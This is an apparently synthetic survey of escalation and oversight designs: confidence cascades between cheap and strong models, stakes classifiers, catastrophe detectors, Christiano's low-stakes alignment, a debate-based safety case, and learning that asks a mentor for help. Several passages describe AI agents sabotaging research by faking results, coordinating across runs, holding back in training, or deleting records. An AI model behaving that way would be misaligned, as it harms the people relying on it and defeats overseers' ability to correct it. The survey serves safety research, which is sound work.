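# Recognizing high-stakes inputs when a model is confident rather than uncertain

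## Two reasons to pass an input to a stronger model

Many AI systems pair a cheap model (the student) with a more capable system (the teacher) that is slower and costs more per question. The student answers most inputs. The teacher may be a larger model, a team of models, or people helped by models. Escalating an input means passing it to the teacher instead of acting on the student's answer.

An operator may want to escalate an input because it is hard and the student will probably get it wrong, or because an error would be ruinous, even if the student is very unlikely to make one. The usual designs act only on difficulty, which they estimate from the student's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer being right. Confidence does not measure the stakes of an input, meaning how much worse the outcome is if the system handles it badly rather than well.

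### Amplification and distillation

In AI safety, the student and the teacher come from a training scheme called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. A human expert, H, breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model, X, answer them, and H combines the results into a final answer. H and the copies of X together form the amplified system. The trainers then distill this system by teaching X to predict its final answers directly, without the intermediate steps. The improved X goes back into the amplified system, which improves as a result, and the process repeats. X answers at random in the first round, so H does all the work,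 but in later rounds H mostly coordinates.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) explains the scheme with the example of a personal assistant. The human asks one copy of the model to find a time for a client's team meetings, another to handle the lunch order and another to work on the client's budget, then combines the results. The next model learns to produce the same results quickly and on its own.

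Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X learned almost as fast this way as it did when trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. X, the student in these experiments, answers every question itself, which it can do because the problems are small.

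On larger problems the distilled model cannot match the amplified system, because one fast model has to reproduce what a team worked out over many calls. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to Christiano's programme, describes each round as two steps forward and one step back, because the distilled model is stronger than the one before it but much weaker than the amplified system it learned from. Zhu's remedy is to train the distilled model to check with its overseer whenever it is uncertain what people would approve of. This does not cover a model that is confident and about to do something that matters a great deal.

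### The confidence cascade

Companies that run language models at scale adopted a similar arrangement to reduce costs. In a cascade, a cheap model processes every input and a more expensive one receives only those the first passes on. In the standard definition, given in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), each model except the last produces an answer and a confidence score, and the cascade moves to the next model if the score is below a threshold. In the same paper, two-model cascades, with chosen thresholds and models chosen from a pool of eight, beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points across five benchmarks.

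*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade on judging tasks, such as deciding which of two chatbot replies is better. The student is Jev, a commercial model that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. The teacher is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment. If Jev's top probability reaches 0.9, its verdict stands; otherwise GPT-6 decides, without access to Jev's verdict. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, the cascade escalated 31.5%, which contained 85% of Jev's errors. The cascade was right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's fee. On two new and harder workloads, with the thresholds set again, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

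So confidence can be used to find hard inputs, at least when the student is unsure where it is wrong. It works less well when something in the input misleads the student. Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones less reliably when the worse reply was more elaborately written, and no better than chance on free-form replies with no reference text to check against.

All of these figures weight every error equally, whatever the verdict was about. That is reasonable for comparing chatbot replies, but operators also use the same mechanism for other tasks. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, study "decision gates", points where a program acts on a model's choice with no person in the loop. One of their examples is a payment system that decides whether to pay, hold or reject an invoice. That system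 would apply the same confidence threshold to a $40 invoice and a $4 million invoice.

### The expected-loss rule

The rule behind these thresholds is short. Suppose that on some input the student errs with probability p_S and the teacher with probability p_T. An error costs L, and escalating costs c in fees and delay. Acting on the student's answer then has an expected cost of p_S·L, and escalating has an expected cost of p_T·L + c. Escalation pays when

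(p_S − p_T)·L > c

or, dividing by L, when p_S > p_T + c/L. If L is the same for every input and p_T is steady, the right-hand side is a single fixed number. Comparing p_S with it amounts to comparing the student's confidence, 1 − p_S, with a fixed threshold, and a confidence cascade is then the correct design.

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 that a classifier should decline to answer when its chance of error exceeds the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. Charles Elkan's 2001 work on cost-sensitive learning covers mistakes that are not equally bad, where the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most probable one. Li and colleagues cite both and note that their own procedure avoids the question of how to weigh these losses. It allows a fixed drop in accuracy of two points and does not assign a loss to each error.

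When L varies from input to input, no single confidence threshold is right. Suppose escalating a question costs $0.10. On a routine question, an error costs $1, and the student errs 5% of the time and the teacher 1%. Escalating saves an average of 4% of $1, or $0.04, which is less than it costs, so the student should answer the question itself. On a high-stakes question, an error costs $1,000,000, and the student errs 0.01% of the time and the teacher 0.001%. Escalating saves an average of 0.009% of $1,000,000, or $90, so the student should escalate. But the student is 95% confident on the routine question and 99.99% confident on the high-stakes one, so any threshold that sends the high-stakes question to the teacher also sends the routine one.

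The correct threshold rises with the stakes. With these figures, the student should escalate a $1 question when its confidence is below 89%, and a $1,000,000 question when its confidence is below about 99.999%.

Setting a very high threshold for every input can cost more than it saves. Suppose one grave question arrives for every ten thousand routine ones. Escalating them all costs about $1,000 and prevents an expected $490 in losses, $400 of it on the routine questions. Escalating only the grave question costs ten cents and prevents the other $90 in expected losses.

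It may also be impossible, because real confidence scores become too coarse well before 99.999%. Jev gave its verdict a probability of exactly 1 on 2,332 of the 4,850 public benchmark items that Li and colleagues examined, and it was right on 97.8% of those according to the benchmarks' labels. Some of the labels are wrong, so the true error rate is lower. But a score that is 1 for nearly half of all inputs cannot distinguish inputs with an error rate of one in a thousand from those with an error rate of one in a hundred thousand.

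Difficulty and stakes can combine in four ways. In the table, escalation again costs ten cents, the confidence threshold is 89%, which suits $1 questions, and the figures for the hard cases are invented but plausible.

| Input | Example | Loss from an error | Student's and teacher's error rates | Expected saving from escalating | An 89% confidence threshold | The expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
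| Easy, low stakes | Choosing a lunch order | $1 | 5%, 1% | $0.04 | Keeps it | Keep it |
| Hard, low stakes | An obscure quiz question | $0.20 | 40%, 10% | $0.06 | Escalates it | Keep it |
| Hard, high stakes | An ambiguous clause in a large contract | $1,000,000 | 40%, 10% | $300,000 | Escalates it | Escalate it |
| Easy, high stakes | A routine-looking transfer of company funds | $1,000,000 | 0.01%, 0.001% | $90 | Keeps it | Escalate it |

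The threshold misroutes both the quiz question and the transfer. Escalating the quiz question wastes four cents, but not escalating the transfer loses almost $90 in expectation. The operator will rarely notice the second mistake, because 9,999 in 10,000 such transfers go through without trouble. In the low-stakes setting, where no small set of decisions matters much, operators can ignore the last two rows.

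Some newer cascades implement part of the full rule. Two of the nine escalation scores that Bouchard tested estimate p_S − p_T, how much more often the next model will be right than the current one, rather than p_S alone. None of the nine estimates L. The general framework would allow a score to include L, since the operator can choose any measure of an answer's quality, but the experiments count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

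### When the teacher makes the same errors

The rule multiplies the stakes by p_S − p_T, which is the chance that the student is wrong and the teacher right, minus the chance that the student is right and the teacher wrong. If this difference is zero, no stakes are high enough to justify escalating. Inputs on which both are wrong cancel out, and escalating them means the operator pays for the teacher and still gets a wrong answer.

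Two studies from 2026 suggest that this overlap can be large where the student is confident. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave Jev and three inexpensive language models the same 5,003 grading decisions, which people had also made. On the errors Jev made with the most confidence, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models from the same vendors also repeated the errors. With those models as teachers and thresholds picked in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 points.

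Li and colleagues report something similar for GPT-6. On the 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was exactly 1, Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two, so escalating all of these items would have changed at most two outcomes.

These numbers may not hold in general. Some of the shared errors come from incorrect labels. When a person rechecked a sample of one benchmark, the evidence did not support the labels on 24 of the 26 items that both Jev and GPT-6 had supposedly missed. In the grading study, nearly all the judges scored work lower than the human raters did on most of the graded scales, which may reflect rating conventions that nobody had told the models about. The overlap also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, a set of hard problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors.

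Bouchard isolates the effect with simulated confidence scores. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model to the cascade raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks. The gains did not persist when scores of the same measured quality also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, because the cascade kept escalating questions that the later models got wrong too.

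A distilled student is certain to share some of its teacher's errors, because it learns from the teacher's answers with no outside check on them. It also makes errors of its own, because it cannot reproduce everything the teacher does. Escalating an input to the teacher corrects only the student's own errors, unless the teacher uses more resources on escalated inputs than it did during training, such as more copies, more time or a person who looks at the case directly.

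When the stakes are high, escalating can be worthwhile even if the teacher repeats most of the student's errors, but not if it repeats all of them. In the grave example, the student errs once in 10,000 questions. If the teacher repeats nine in ten of those errors and adds none of its own, escalating a question saves $10 on average and costs ten cents. Correcting one student error in a thousand would be enough to cover that cost.

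### The stakes of an input and the danger of an answer

To apply the full rule, a system needs an estimate of L. A model that supplies one is called a stakes classifier. It reads an input and estimates how much harm a wrong response could do. It can be a separate language model or an activation probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the student's internal numerical state. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Zhu stated the requirement formally. Whenever the person it serves would consider an action high-impact, the system should classify it as high-impact with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether a weak model can meet that requirement.

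A catastrophe detector instead checks whether a proposed output or action would be catastrophic, meaning so bad that it must not happen even once.

Suppose a hospital's assistant receives a question about the dose of a common drug for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The stakes are high before the student answers, so a stakes classifier should flag the question. A catastrophe detector examines the answer. It should allow the correct dose or a suggestion to ask the pharmacist, but stop a dose ten times too large. By contrast, a request to free some disk space looks harmless, and a stakes classifier that reads only the request is unlikely to flag it. If the student then proposes a command that deletes the only copy of the patient records, a catastrophe detector that reads the command can still stop it.

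They also need different knowledge. A classifier can recognize that children's doses matter without being able to work out the right one. The detector has to tell whether 50 milligrams or 500 is right for a particular child and drug, and the student may have lost that knowledge in distillation. The classifier's task is easier, but it sends every dosing question to the teacher, at c each, even though the student would have answered most of them correctly. A good detector sends only the few that the student answers incorrectly.

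An operator can run the classifier before the student answers and the detector after. A catastrophic answer from the student then takes effect only if the classifier fails to flag the input and the detector fails to flag the output. How often that happens again depends on overlapping errors, since a detector built from a model similar to the student may accept the tenfold dose for the same reason the student proposed it.

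## Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

The expected-loss rule treats stakes as a property of a single input. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, applies the term to a whole setting. In 2021 he defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano argued that developers mainly need a good training objective in a low-stakes setting, but that in a high-stakes setting they also need assurance about decisions unlike any the system faced in training.

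### The definition

An AI system receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. The definition uses three further quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system at every later step.
- ρ is the most that one decision can matter. At any step, the utilities U[t](y) and U[t](y′) of two possible outputs differ by at most ρ.
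- k is the retraining delay. Developers have time to train the system on all data up to step t before it makes its decision at step t + k.

The goal is for a model's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most O(ρk√T), where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. This shortfall is called regret. The product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before retraining corrects it, and the bound is informative only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

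U[t] includes all the later consequences of a decision. Deleting a company's backups may do no harm that day, but it immediately lowers U[t] by the expected loss from not having them. A decision that let the system corrupt its own training or seize resources from people would lower U[t] enormously. A setting is therefore low-stakes only if no AI system in it can do such things quickly.

In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano said he prefers this assumption because it describes the domain, not the algorithm. If researchers assume that a model will adopt whatever objective they train it on, they risk assuming away most of the difficulty. They have less room to do that if they assume instead that nothing in the domain can go wrong very fast.

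### Why retraining is enough when stakes are low

The argument is simplest when k = 1, meaning the system learns from each decision before it makes the next. Let y[t] be the output of the actual model at step t, and y\*[t] the output of an aligned model of similar ability.

The first step shows that total regret is the sum of the losses from each decision. Regret is the difference between the utility an aligned system would achieve, U[1](y\*[1]), and the utility the actual system achieves, U[T](y[T]). Since U[t] assumes aligned behaviour after step t, U[t](y[t]) is the utility of following the model's decision at step t with aligned behaviour. U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) is the utility of the same behaviour, so the two are equal. When U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) is summed over all steps, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, leaving the total regret.

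Suppose a system makes three decisions, and aligned behaviour throughout would be worth $100. The first decision is $3 worse than the aligned choice, the second is just as good and the third is $2 worse. The achievable total falls from $100 to $97, stays there, then falls to $95. The regret is $5, the sum of the three losses.

The second step uses online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they act. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, makes a small correction to the model after each example or batch. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in) and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed, total regret grows no faster than √T. The √T comes from a trade-off in choosing the step size η, which scales the corrections. Let D be the distance from the first model to the best one and G the steepest slope of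 the loss. Slow learning adds about D²/η to the regret, and overshooting adds about ηG²T. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes both terms equal to DG√T, where G is proportional to ρ.

This guarantee does not require future inputs to resemble past ones. When a company launches a new product, its support system may answer questions about it badly for a while. Developers add those questions to the training data and the answers improve. Each bad answer in the meantime does at most ρ harm, so the total harm during this period is small if ρ is small.

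The argument is heuristic for neural networks, because the proof requires convex losses and theirs are not convex. Christiano replies that training's failure to find the best model handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks much the same explanation would support the regret bound. He said he would change his mind if experiments showed that online bounds fail in practice.

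Christiano's reply supports a comparison with the best model that training can find, which is weaker than a comparison with the best decisions available. A company could not use it to judge whether its staff would have done better without the system. Nobody can compute U[t] exactly either, because the right decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano accepts the weaker goal of doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time.

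### A worked example

If ρ = $10, k = 1,000 and T = 100 million, then √T = 10,000 and the bound on total regret, ignoring the constant factor, is $10 × 1,000 × 10,000 = $100 million, or $1 per decision. If each decision earns the company $5, the bound guarantees that it keeps most of its $500 million.

Now suppose the stakes of a single decision can reach $1,000,000. The bound becomes $10 trillion, or $100,000 per decision, which is too loose to be useful for a system that earns $5 per decision. The system could lose ρk = $1 billion before the first retraining takes effect, which is twice the total earnings from all its decisions.

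Even if developers could retrain after every decision, the bound would still be $100 per decision. Waiting for the average to improve does not help much either, because with k = 1,000 the bound returns to $1 per decision only after 10^18 decisions, ten billion times as many as before.

When a single error can end the whole enterprise, later good decisions cannot make up for it. Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that behaves well except on one decision in a quadrillion, when it starts killing people. Its average performance would look excellent, and it could fail this way without any change in the distribution of its inputs. The fatal case may be too rare to appear in training, but the system will encounter it if it runs for long enough. Christiano treats preventing such cases as the other half of the problem, which his earlier model of catastrophes addresses.

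### From a whole setting to single inputs

Since ρ is a maximum over all steps, one high-stakes input among 100 million makes the whole setting high-stakes. Escalation could connect the two senses of "high-stakes", as applied to inputs and to settings. This reasoning is an inference from the definition, and Christiano did not prove it.

Suppose a stakes classifier sends the teacher every input on which the choice of output could matter by more than $10. The student receives only the remaining inputs, so ρ = $10 and the student's bound returns to $1 per decision. But if the classifier misses a single million-dollar input, the student's ρ is $1,000,000 again and the bound becomes useless.

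Counting the missed inputs separately is more informative. Suppose $1 million is at stake in one of every 10,000 inputs, or 10,000 out of 100 million, and the classifier misses 1% of these. Then 100 reach the student. If the student errs on one in 10,000 of them, the expected loss is $10,000, which hardly matters. But if whatever caused the classifier to miss these inputs also misleads the student, the student might err on all 100. That would cost $100 million, as much as the entire bound on losses from the ordinary decisions. And if a single error would be a catastrophe in the strict sense, even an expected 0.01 errors may be too many.

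Stakes in Christiano's sense depend on every output the student could give, including absurd ones. An assistant that can run any command on a hospital's computers could delete the patient records in reply to any request, so every input it receives is high-stakes, and a classifier that applied the definition literally would escalate all of them. The operator can lower ρ directly by limiting what the student's outputs can do, for instance by capping payments or keeping backups that the student cannot reach. A catastrophe detector that blocked every ruinous command would also lower ρ.

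### Harm that builds up from small decisions

A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people did not understand what AI systems were doing there, the systems could still do great harm through a thousand small steps. He told Filan that his default picture of failure is similar. The world gradually goes wrong while people understand less and less of what is happening, and they end up like a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything.

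A test that examines one input at a time would miss a large loss spread over many inputs. Suppose a purchasing system favours one supplier in a way that costs its owner 50 cents per order. Over 100 million orders the loss is $50 million, but the loss on each order is far below a $10 threshold for escalation.

The regret bound does not rule this out, because it assumes an objective that measures the harm. If the people who grade the orders cannot see the 50 cents, retraining will not remove the bias, and the loss will grow in proportion to T rather than √T.

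### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes such persistent errors in the bound. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. The sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides which one wins.

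Even if the training works as intended, the agent will be wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases. The bound then becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). In the worked example with ρ = $10, an ε′ of 1% adds $10 million to the original $100 million. After a trillion decisions, the first term is $10 billion and the second is $100 billion. More retraining under the same objective does not shrink the second term.

The sketch rests on four claims:

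1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate does not drift above a somewhat higher level, ε, once the agent is in use.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third and fourth claims need the low-stakes assumption. To support the third, developers continue the debates while the agent works, judge every action and retrain the agent every k steps. For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They argue that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent cannot make that many errors in one run. For example, a hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions per run and errs on 0.1% of them makes about ten errors per run. If Z is 100, the agent will almost certainly make too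 few errors for sabotage, provided that the errors are not concentrated in a few runs.

The working conditions keep Z high. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre so that errors do not accumulate across runs. The authors admit this may fail. Copies of the same model might coordinate across runs without communicating, and a series of slightly misleading papers could do damage that no check on a single paper would find.

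The sketch singles out one output, the final paper, for extra care. A specially trained checker debates the paper n times, and developers use it only if it passes every time. The designers chose this output in advance because it is what leaves the datacentre, so no model has to read the paper and recognize that it matters.

In a high-stakes setting the third and fourth claims both fail, and Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be in such settings. They hope that early systems, kept under careful conditions, can do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. They also have two ideas for extending the argument:

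- Developers could apply the debate and retraining to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. With many candidates to choose from, the final action could have a lower error rate than the average candidate. The authors think this might repair the third claim, but only part of the fourth.
- To show that a model is not holding back in training, developers may need ways to find situations in which it would behave badly. The same methods could produce training data that closely resembles real use. The authors also find it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes about serious matters, in which case the remaining errors would be minor.

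They say that they are far from confident in these techniques. Neither idea involves sorting inputs by their stakes.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Another body of theory drops the low-stakes assumption and lets the system ask for help. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which pays $1 a day forever and the other nothing, and its first press is final. If it has no information about which is which, no learning method can do well in both possible worlds. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state with permanent losses a trap. Most earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumed that there were no traps or that the agent could start again. Many of the algorithms with these guarantees explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

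Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some fixed q.

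The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, because the advisor never enters one. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent updates its beliefs on everything it sees and discards hypotheses that become very improbable.

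Kosoy's main theorem bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses, and a corollary gives a bound for each one. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of tomorrow's reward relative to today's, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Let A be the number of actions, and τ a measure of how costly a non-fatal error can be, averaged over the hypotheses. Define Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/q + A) · (τ + 1))^(1/4). For γ close enough to 1, there are a constant C and a policy such that, whichever hypothesis is true:

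- regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below CΞ(1 − γ)^(1/4);
- for every K, the probability of more than K delegations is at most C[Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K)(N⁶(ln N)³(1/q + A)³/(1 − γ))^(1/4)].

To be close enough to 1, γ must at least satisfy γ ≥ 1 − (τ + 1)³ · min(q, 1/A)/(N² ln N). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the bound on the number of delegations grows by about a factor of ten. Both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^1.5, which is a serious limit because a realistic list of ways the world might work would be very long.

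The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) mentions related results that Kosoy left out of the paper it announces. In one, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not have mitigated alone. The main theorem, however, requires an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake, and it gives no way to find one.

### Asking for help on unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a finite list of hypotheses. At each step t, the agent sees an input x[t], described by n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ[t](x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's product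 minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The authors want total regret, and not just average regret, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero. Their central assumption is called local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, there must be a constant λ such that, for all inputs x and x′ and every step t,

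|μ[t](x, π(x)) − μ[t](x, π(x′))| ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

In words, what the mentor did for a similar input is almost as safe as what they would do now.

This assumption is not enough. The first theorem states that for any algorithm whose share of questions approaches zero, worst-case expected regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. That range is split into many sections, each with its own safe action, and an answer in one section gives no information about another.

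Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, two possible actions and λ = 1. A wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. An agent that asks in only a few sections guesses wrong about 500,000 times, so its chance of getting through all the steps safely is less than one in 100,000. A stakes classifier would have little to flag, since no single decision is very dangerous.

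The positive theorem adds an assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, d, a measure of how many different patterns of answers it can produce when an opponent chooses the inputs. The other requires only finite VC dimension, d, a less demanding measure, but the inputs must be partly random: no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With two possible actions, the authors' algorithm then satisfies:

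- expected regret of O((dλ/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T);
- an expected number of questions of O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Δⁿ)), where Δ is the largest distance between any two inputs seen.

The Littlestone version does not involve σ. Another theorem gives the same regret bound when losses add up instead of multiplying, and a standard technique extends the results to more than two actions.

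The algorithm uses a standard learning method called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and proposes an action. The agent then searches the inputs it previously asked the mentor about because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one on which the mentor took the same action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks for help. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one, since by local generalization an action copied from a nearby input is almost as safe as the mentor's own. The number of mistakes grows with T, but the harm per mistake shrinks fast enough that the total harm falls.

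This algorithm is an alternative to recognizing stakes. It doesn't estimate how much harm an error would do, and it doesn't use the agent's confidence. An agent that is sure of its answer still asks for help if the input is far from every relevant example.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds with infinitely many states, permanent consequences and no second attempts. Regret is measured against a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently, so if the agent ruins its prospects on the first step, everything it loses afterwards counts. Under similar assumptions, with local generalization now applied to how actions change the world, regret is O(λ · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)) and the number of questions is O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ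 + E[Δⁿ])). In the Littlestone version the 1/σ terms disappear. Average regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help therefore both approach zero. This agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can eventually outperform a mediocre advisor.

When inputs are complex, the agent asks for help less often over time, but the rate falls very slowly. If ten numbers describe each input, and ignoring constants, the agent in the 2024 paper still asks on one step in ten after 10^42 steps. The 2025 version reaches that rate after 10^22 steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of examples collected in advance would remove much of the need to ask.

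### What counts as a similar input

Whether local generalization holds depends on how distance between inputs is measured. Plaut and colleagues note that a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, local generalization would fail under a measure based on size alone. They answer that the two X-rays would then not really be similar, and a better description would place them far apart.

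The inequality implies that a suitable measure has to reflect consequences. Suppose the mentor's action on x is perfectly safe, while copying their action from x′ would mean certain catastrophe. The left-hand side is then 1, so the two inputs must be at least 1/λ apart. Whoever supplies the measure has to know, at least implicitly, which small differences are dangerous. The agent does not need to know λ or how the measure works, but it needs exact distances to earlier inputs. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which it calls a major open problem. It also reports that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are partly random.

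The method can also waste the mentor's time, since it refers even trivial inputs to the mentor if they are unfamiliar. Its guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost always safe mentor exists for it.

The approach is most vulnerable on familiar inputs. Suppose a payment system has asked its mentor about hundreds of invoices from one supplier, and the mentor approved them all. A new invoice arrives with the same layout and amount, but one digit of the bank account number has changed. If the measure compares the text of the invoices, the new one is very close to the others, so the system will pay it without asking, although the money may be going to a thief.

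## Can a weak model tell that a decision matters? Two opposed views

A system that escalates high-stakes decisions would have to recognize that the invoice with the altered account number needs a check, even though it looks like hundreds of harmless ones. In 2018 several researchers argued over whether a weak model can recognize such decisions, mostly in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a post by the independent researcher Wei Dai about Christiano's programme. Christiano held that noticing a high-stakes decision is much easier than making it well. Zhu held that a well-meaning AI is unsafe unless it knows which actions to check first, and he doubted that a system unlike a human could learn this. His side of the exchange is collected in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*.

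In *Corrigibility*, Christiano calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of their resources. Other writers often applied the term more narrowly, to behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. A system that is corrigible in Christiano's sense should ask before doing anything drastic, so it must be able to recognize drastic actions.

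### Why noticing might be easy

Christiano mainly argues that a system can know it should ask without knowing the right answer. It mostly needs to consider whether anyone can undo an action and how much the action uses up. His example is a binding agreement that constrains everything the AI does from then on. A system might need very little sophistication to notice that signing such an agreement is a big deal, even if it would need a lot to work out which ones are good.

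The same test works on smaller decisions. A student with no information about property prices can still identify a 30-year lease as a longer commitment for a company than a hotel booking, and can pass the lease to the teacher.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* makes a similar claim about catastrophes. Zhu wrote it to explain Christiano's views, not his own, and Christiano endorsed it as a reasonable account. The FAQ argues that even if an AI with an alien way of thinking gets the details of human values wrong, this matters little as long as it avoids major catastrophes, such as nuclear wars. It says that these are "pretty obvious", that people would plainly disapprove of actions that lead to them, and that the AI will learn to avoid them if it gets the right training data. The FAQ also quotes Christiano as saying that a system needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its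 user would not approve of being killed. He adds that even a rather inaccurate model of what people want would lead the system to ask them.

Christiano also gave a reason to expect recognition to keep up with ability. If a system can devise a plan that scores well because it kills someone, it can probably notice that the plan involves killing, because it used that knowledge to devise the plan. He called this an assumption and described a case in which it fails. A system may learn only that an action tends to go with good results, not why. If the action works by hurting someone, the system can't tell that from what it knows.

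He set such cases aside because a well-motivated human assistant would make the same mistake, he saw no clever design that would avoid it and remain competitive, and he had little reason to think it worse than other mistakes an AI might make. These reasons support working on something else first, but they do not show that a weak model would recognize the danger.

### High-impact calibration

The opposing case starts from Zhu's requirement that a system, S, should miss at most a small share, ε, of the actions that the person it assists, A, would consider high-impact. Zhu called such a system "high-impact calibrated" and made six claims about it:

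1. Without calibration, catastrophic errors can occur.
2. Corrigibility depends on calibration, because the system has to know which actions to check with the person.
3. The system must learn calibration from examples of low-impact and high-impact actions, and then generalize correctly to new cases.
4. To generalize reliably, it needs the concepts that A uses.
5. It cannot learn those concepts unless it knows how to pursue A's values in the way that A does.
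6. If its "brain" starts out very different from A's, it cannot model A's concepts unless it is significantly smarter than A.

The claims lead to a dilemma. A system no smarter than A will miss some high-stakes actions, and a system smart enough to learn A's concepts from the outside is hard to trust.

In the thread, Christiano rejected claims 2, 4 and 5 and the conclusion. On claim 2, he said that a system that fails to see the moral importance of a decision may do great damage but is not behaving incorrigibly. Zhu then restated the claim: an AI that does not know when to ask is unsafe even if it is corrigible. Christiano agreed that the AI should consult people about such decisions, but said that simple arguments about irreversibility and resource use would mostly be enough. On claim 4, he said that sharing A's concepts is one way to generalize reliably but not the only one. He did not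 understand what claim 5 meant or why it might be true.

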